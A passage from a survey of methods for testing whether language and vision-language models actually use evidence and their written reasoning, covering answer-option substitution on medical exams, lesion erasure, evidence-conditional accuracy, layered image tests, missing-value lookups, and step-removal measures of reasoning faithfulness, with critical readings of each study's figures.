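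*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) applied the method to 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new phrase was correct. Six models answered both versions of each question and were told to reason step by step. The figures below come from the article's table because its text assigns three of the drops to the wrong models.

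| Model | Original | "None of the other answers" | Fewer correct, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 26 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both. They interpret the drops as a sign of pattern matching. But in the original, a model only has to find the best option, while after the replacement it has to be confident enough to reject every option, even when one seems fairly good.

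Some questions no longer have a clear answer once the correct option is removed. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the name for an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The right answer is "a fetus", but without that option, "an embryo" looks acceptable. The clinician's check should have removed such cases from the medical study, though a model may still treat a question as ambiguous where one clinician didn't.

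People also find questions harder when "None of the above" is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues cite a study of exams in which average scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions. If students who understand the subject lose marks this way, a similar drop in a model's accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model isn't reasoning.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues acknowledge that models may also avoid the phrase because it is seldom the right answer in ordinary tests. In their results, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 66% to 9% on the English version of MMLU. Random guessing would select the phrase about a quarter of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been avoiding it or strongly favoring particular wrong options.

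Tam and colleagues provide the best evidence that part of the drop comes from the format. They trained one version of Llama 3 8B on ordinary questions and another on questions that included "None of the above". When that phrase was correct, the second version was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the first. Their accuracy on ordinary questions was almost identical (63.6% and 63.2%), so the second version had apparently learned to choose the phrase rather than learned more about the subjects. It chose the phrase too readily, since its accuracy when the phrase was wrong was 54.7%, compared with 64.1% for the first version.

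The subject also makes a large difference. Across 28 models, accuracy dropped by 18% in college mathematics and by 66% in business ethics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question first and then find that it isn't listed, whereas in ethics it more often has to compare the options with each other, and one of them will always be the best.

High accuracy after the replacement is easier to interpret than a drop. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 57 of the 68 modified questions, so it can't have depended on recognising the correct option. It may still have used recall, because a model that has memorised the original answer can choose "None of the other answers" when that answer is missing, without any medical reasoning. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found larger average drops on the public MMLU questions (57%) than on a private set of university entrance questions (50%), which they take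 as a sign of contamination. This comparison is weak evidence because the two sets cover different subjects.

A paired version of the test would deal with the bias for or against the phrase. The tester would put the phrase in place of the right option once and a wrong option once, and count a question as correct only if the model got both versions right. A model that always or never chose the phrase would score 0%.

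The replacement still lowers newer models' accuracy. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on medical questions in seven versions, and the replacement caused the largest drop of any change to the options. GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% accuracy but answered only 58.0% of the questions correctly in all seven versions. The 58.0% can't be higher than its accuracy on the hardest version, so any unfairness in the "none" test affects this figure too. The original questions are no longer much use for comparing the best models, since several scored above 96% on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard in April 2026, and the leaderboard no longer adds new models.

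### Following the evidence without reasoning from it

If a model's answers reliably change to match new evidence, they must depend on something in that evidence, but not necessarily on the feature that justifies the answer.

Patients with a collapsed lung, for example, often have a drain in their chest, so a model could learn to report a collapsed lung whenever it sees a drain. Swapping in another patient's X-ray usually changes the lung and the drain together, so this model would pass both the same-answer and the opposite-answer swaps much of the time. Its answers would follow the image, but it would miss a collapsed lung in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

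To test whether answers depend on the visible evidence, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) removes only the lesion, the abnormal area that justifies the answer. Matched control edits leave the lesion in place, which shows whether editing alone affects the model. The study also measures how often models report a finding on images that never had a lesion. If a model does so 30% of the time, a rate of 30% after erasure is its usual false-alarm rate. Answers persist after the erasure, and the study's reference models are Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem is not confined to older systems.

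*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares answers to the real image with answers to five alternatives, including a blank image, no image and a damaged one. One alternative is the original image cut into small patches and rearranged, which keeps the texture but destroys the layout. A model that still answers correctly may be relying on texture. Another is a similar-looking image with a different correct answer. A model cannot pass that test just by recognising the body part, though this may have been enough when GPT-5 scored 90.9% with unrelated options.

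A model that responds to the lesion itself may still have learned only to link an appearance with a label. Gu and colleagues treat such links as shallow, although recognising a disease by its appearance is also a large part of a radiologist's skill. The link is enough for a question about recognising a fracture, but not for one where the model must combine the fracture with the patient's history to choose a treatment.

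To test multi-step reasoning, a tester has to change each piece of evidence separately and predict the answer each time. Changing only the ferry's departure time can't expose a model that always subtracts two hours. If the ferry still leaves at nine but is three hours late, the correct answer is "six", but that model would answer "seven". A model that gets many such combinations right, including ones it is unlikely to have seen, is probably using both the departure time and the delay. The test doesn't show how the model combines them internally, but a rule that gives the right answer for every departure time and delay is the subtraction the item was meant to test.

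## Whether the available evidence supports the answer

Even a model that uses evidence well may not receive the evidence it needs to answer a question. For instance, a search may return the wrong document, or a video tool may skip the few seconds that matter. If the model still answers correctly, its measured accuracy rises, even though the evidence it received may not support the answer.

### Splitting accuracy by the evidence available

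Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *ViewCraft*, study how to choose the video frames or parts of an image that a model sees. Let E mean that the evidence needed for the answer reached the model in legible form. They split accuracy into two parts:

P(correct) = P(E) × P(correct | E) + P(not E) × P(correct | not E)

The first product is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with the needed evidence, and the second is the share it answers correctly without it. These two invented models both get 60 of 100 questions right:

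| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the evidence arrives | 80 | 50 |
| Correct with the evidence | 56 of 80 (70%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Correct without the evidence | 4 of 20 (20%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Total correct | 60 | 60 |

Model B gives a quarter of its correct answers when the evidence is missing, compared with only one in 15 for model A. The two models also need different fixes. If the evidence were always present and the questions were equally hard, B would score about 90% but A only 70%, so A needs to get better at reading the evidence.

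The first product still includes answers that didn't depend on the evidence, because a model can have the right document and still answer from memory. Model B gets 30% right without evidence, so it would probably have got about 15 of the 50 questions right even if it hadn't been given the evidence for them. The evidence therefore added about 30 correct answers for model B. The same calculation gives 40 for model A.

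### Correct answers with the wrong film

To estimate P(correct | not E), Xu and colleagues took 64 questions about suspense films that a model had answered correctly and replaced the frames with ones from another film. The model still answered 12 correctly (19%, 95% confidence interval 11–30%). None of its outputs contained a refusal or a comment that the film didn't fit the question.

*Video-Holmes* (Cheng, Ge and colleagues, 2025), the source of these questions, gives six options for each one. Random guessing would therefore get 10 or 11 of the 64 right, so a score of 12 is no evidence of anything better than guessing. If the model had often answered from the wording or from memory, questions it could answer that way should have been common among those it had already got right. However, the wrong film may have hidden some of this ability by pointing to a wrong option.

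The 19% may be too low for ordinary cases of missing evidence. When a tool skips the decisive frames, the model still gets frames showing the right characters and setting, which can help it rule out some options. Removing only the decisive frames would give a better estimate.

How much unsupported answers add to a model's score depends on both this rate and how often evidence is missing. On separate Video-Holmes questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.8% without ViewCraft's help. If 19% of its answers without evidence were correct, those answers contributed at most 14 of the 41 points. This maximum assumes the model was always right when it had the evidence. If it was right less often, it must have had the evidence more often to reach the same score, which leaves fewer unsupported answers. If the rate was 30%, the top of the interval, the maximum is 25 points. The probe is too small to show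 whether unsupported answers make up a minor part of the score or most of it.

### Images delivered in layers

In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) controlled which evidence a model received and when. Their Layered-VQA test has 300 questions about 93 images. Each image is a stack of layers, one for the background and one for each object, and the researchers marked the layers needed to answer each question. The questions have no answer options.

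In one condition, models saw the complete image and all the numbered layers, and had to list the layers that supported their answer. Eleven open models answered 58.7% of the questions correctly on average, but gave a correct answer with exactly the right layers only 9.0% of the time. Gemini-3.7-Flash did best, with 88.3% of its answers correct and 47.4% both correct and supported by exactly the right layers.

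One extra or missing layer is enough to fail this standard. About 97% of the layers Gemini-3.7-Flash cited were right, but it left out nearly a quarter of those it should have cited. The open models made more serious mistakes, and only 57% of their cited layers were right. Some of these models cited layers that didn't exist, so they may have found the answer in the complete image and then confused the layer numbers.

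The citations are also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. On average, the open models cited exactly the right layers for about 15% of their correct answers and 12% of their wrong ones. A user who trusted only answers with perfect citations would gain little accuracy and discard most of the correct answers.

In other conditions, the layers arrived one at a time, so the researchers knew when the needed evidence became available. On average, 39.3% of the open models' correct answers appeared before that evidence arrived. Excluding these answers lowered the open models' accuracy from 42.0% to 27.0%, and the same exclusion lowered Gemini-3.7-Flash's from 83.5% to 63.5%.

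These early answers show that a model could often reach the right answer without the marked evidence, but not that its final answer ignored the evidence. The conversation continued until every layer had arrived, and only the final answer counted. A model might guess that a car is red, then keep that answer because a later layer shows a red car. The instructions also called for an answer or a clarifying question at every turn, which encouraged early guesses. Changing the late layer to show a blue car would reveal whether the model still used that layer.

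A model may fail to answer from evidence that is sufficient for a person. The open models were 45.5% accurate when they received only the smallest set of layers from which a person could answer, and 60.4% accurate when they received the complete image. Accuracy fell by 22.8 points on questions about relations between objects and by 8.1 points on questions about single objects. The models may have had difficulty combining separate layers, or lacked background clues that had helped them guess. P(correct | E) therefore depends on how the evidence is presented as well as on whether it is there.

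### One visible prompt with two hidden answers

Deciding which evidence an answer needs usually takes human judgement. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) uses artificial tasks in which a program can decide. The model sees a table of five candidates, with one field missing, and has to name the only candidate who qualifies or reply that the table doesn't establish who that is. The model is told that missing means unknown and that it may look up one value.

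Suppose a table shows that Ada qualifies and that Ben would also qualify if his missing field were "yes". If the field is actually "no", the correct answer is Ada. If it is "yes", both qualify, and the correct answer is "not established". A model that names Ada without looking up the field is right in the first case and wrong in the second, even though its input is the same in both.

The program tries every possible value of the missing field. If the correct answer changes, any definite answer given without the lookup is unsupported. This check doesn't use the hidden value, so it finds lucky answers as well as errors.

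In 64 cases that required a lookup, Qwen3-32B gave 21 unsupported answers, 10 wrong and 11 right by accident. It was correct in 54 cases (84%), but the available evidence supported its answer in only 43 (67%). An unsupported answer is right in one of the two completions, so counting errors finds only about half of the unsupported answers. When the program then looked up the missing value, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 right ones.

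A larger experiment tested whether the new information caused such corrections or whether a second chance to answer was enough. Qwen3-32B gave 33 unsupported answers in 512 first responses. Bronder continued each of those conversations three times from that point, with a different lookup result each time. The model withdrew all 33 answers when the result contradicted them, but kept all 33 when the result supported them or the lookup returned no value. A second chance to answer was therefore not enough to change its answers.

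The 33 answers came from 31 tables, and on 29 of these the model made the mistake in only one of two attempts. Testing each item once would therefore miss many items on which a model sometimes guesses. Gemma 4 used the lookup in all 512 responses and never gave an unsupported answer. Real documents seldom mark missing information so clearly, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Partial clues and hedged guesses

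Evidence can also narrow the answer without settling it. The cut ferry passage makes "probably before nine" a reasonable reply, while random letters justify no reply about the time at all. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, built a test around this difference. ClueProbe has 1,721 questions about 598 short, silent videos, in three groups:

- *Answerable* questions, which the video settles. The right response is a definite answer.
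- *Guessable* questions, where visible clues narrow the answer. The right response is a guess that admits uncertainty. One video shows a worker scraping a patch of floor beside finished flooring, which suggests what work comes next.
- *Unanswerable* questions, where nothing visible helps, such as why someone turned their head when the cause is out of view. The right response is to decline.

The researchers used a plain prompt that asked for a brief answer and a second prompt that offered all three kinds of response. For three of the ten models, the table shows the share of each group that received the right response.

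| Model and prompt | Answerable | Guessable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, plain | 97.7% | 3.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, three choices | 92.4% | 49.8% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, plain | 96.7% | 2.1% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, three choices | 95.7% | 24.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, plain | 88.6% | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, three choices | 89.3% | 1.6% | 86.8% |

With the plain prompt, every model gave definite answers to at least 92.8% of the guessable questions. On average, the content of 76.8% of their responses matched the guess that the annotators considered reasonable. The video doesn't show the true answer, so a matching response could still be false. Without the video, the models matched the guess 47.6% of the time, so the question's wording and general knowledge accounted for much of their success.

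The second prompt led models to decline to answer more often, even when there were useful clues. Qwen3-VL-8B declined 51.3% of the guessable questions and GPT-6.1 Terra declined 19.6%. A test that labels every question as either answerable or unanswerable would count these refusals as correct.

Zhang and colleagues also measure how well the type of response reflects the evidence:

evidence sensitivity = 100 × I(L; R) / H(L)

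L is the question's group and R is the type of response. H(L) is the uncertainty about the group before seeing the response, and I(L; R) is how much of that uncertainty the response type removes. The score is 0 if a model responds in the same way to all three groups and 100 if the response type always identifies the group. A model that answers every answerable question and declines all the others scores 61.6. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 18.2 with the plain prompt and 44.9 with the other prompt. The score doesn't depend on whether the responses are appropriate, so a model that declined every answerable question and answered all the others would also score 61.6. The measure is therefore useful only alongside the separate rates.

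Models declined to answer more often when the video was blank than when a normal video lacked the necessary detail. With the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73% of questions about a blank video, but only 40% of a sample of questions that couldn't be answered from a normal video. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 43% and 27%. Tests that use only blank inputs can therefore overestimate how well a model detects insufficient evidence.

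A training experiment suggests that models can learn to make this distinction. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same new questions, but gave them different target responses for the 147 guessable ones. The copy trained to decline these questions declined 91.6% of the test's guessable questions and 15.7% of its answerable ones. The copy trained to guess gave a suitable guess to 40.4% of the guessable questions, up from 1.6%, without declining more of the answerable ones. However, it hedged on some questions that the video settled, which lowered its score on answerable questions by about six points.

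### Cited evidence and plausible explanations

Models can add an accurate citation after reaching an answer, so a model's explanation may not show which evidence it used. A simple check is to remove the cited document and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need that document, though it may have used the document the first time.

A reasoning trace that resembles the accepted explanation is also weak evidence. Cheng and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, compare traces with descriptions of the films and explanations of the correct answers. The share of correct answers whose reasoning it judged substantially wrong ranged from 6% for GPT-4o and two other models to 24% for InternVL3-8B.

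These figures are probably too low. DeepSeek-R1 classified 1,385 responses by Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, of which 289 were correct, or 21%, compared with 17% for random guessing. The correction for guessing implies that about three-quarters of the correct answers were luck, but DeepSeek-R1 classified the reasoning as sound for 82% of the correct answers. Some of the difference may come from partial clues, which the correction ignores. But a trace supporting the correct option will tend to resemble the official explanation, regardless of how the model chose that option.

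### Removing single steps from a trace

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested directly whether written steps affect the answer. They had 16 models solve up to six kinds of task step by step, treated each sentence as a step, and asked for the answer again after removing one step or keeping only one. They define:

necessity = steps whose removal changes the answer / all steps

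sufficiency = steps that give the same answer on their own / all steps

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If removing two of six steps changes the answer and one step is enough on its own, the score is 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28. The table shows some results for judging whether film reviews are positive and for GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
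|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write decorative steps, while models trained by reinforcement learning to reason use theirs. The results don't support such a clear division, partly because the prompts in their review tests still included the review. GPT-5.4 could classify it again without using the remaining steps. The steps' low necessity shows that the model can classify a short review without them, which is unsurprising, but not that it ignored them the first time.

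A sentence also scores lower on necessity when another sentence repeats its content. Suppose a model writes "The ferry left at nine, two hours late. Nine minus two is seven. So it was due at seven." The second and third sentences both give the answer, so removing either one leaves it in the other. Neither is necessary by this measure, even if the model needed the subtraction to find the answer.

The paper's reply is that k independent routes to the answer would cap necessity at 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would require an implausible 1,000 routes. But the inequality implies that k is at most 1,000, not at least 1,000. Two complete routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because removing any single step leaves one route intact.

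The high scores are doubtful for another reason. A review is either positive or negative, so random answers would match o4-mini's original answer about half the time. A single step on its own led to that answer only 1.6% of the time. Blank or unreadable replies would produce this pattern, since they would count as changed answers when a step was removed and as failures when a step stood alone. Kimi-K2.5 similarly scored 0% on the reviews when told to answer in one word. A model that knew nothing would get about half of them right, so this score doesn't prove, as the paper claims, that the model can't answer without reasoning.

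The scores can depend heavily on extracting the model's answers correctly. On a news classification task, the researchers' software first gave Claude Opus an accuracy of 27% and a necessity of 73%. After they found and fixed an error in how it extracted answers, accuracy rose to 86% and necessity fell to 3.5%.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) suggests a better way to test steps. It identifies "shortcut" steps that give the answer away, because they either lead to it on their own or contain the marked final answer. A tester can remove these first and see whether the remaining steps still lead to the answer.

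A step's position in the trace also matters. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. This probability often settled at a high value in a single step, well before the trace ended. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. A trace can therefore have many unnecessary steps at the end even if the earlier ones produced the answer.

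*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that a model needs its trace on "maximally serial" tasks, which it can't solve by doing all the work at once. If a tester replaces the trace with text that doesn't depend on the trace's content, accuracy falls to what the model could achieve without a trace, regardless of its training. On the simple factual questions described earlier, by contrast, repeating "Let me think." preserved part of the benefit. The same model may therefore need its written steps for a long calculation but not for a familiar fact.

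Changing a step can show more than deleting it. With the model that invents a seven o'clock timetable from random letters and answers "seven", a tester can change the timetable in the trace to six o'clock, remove any later steps, and let the model continue. If it now answers "six", the invented timetable can determine its answer. If it still answers "seven", something else probably led to that answer, and the timetable may only have been a justification.
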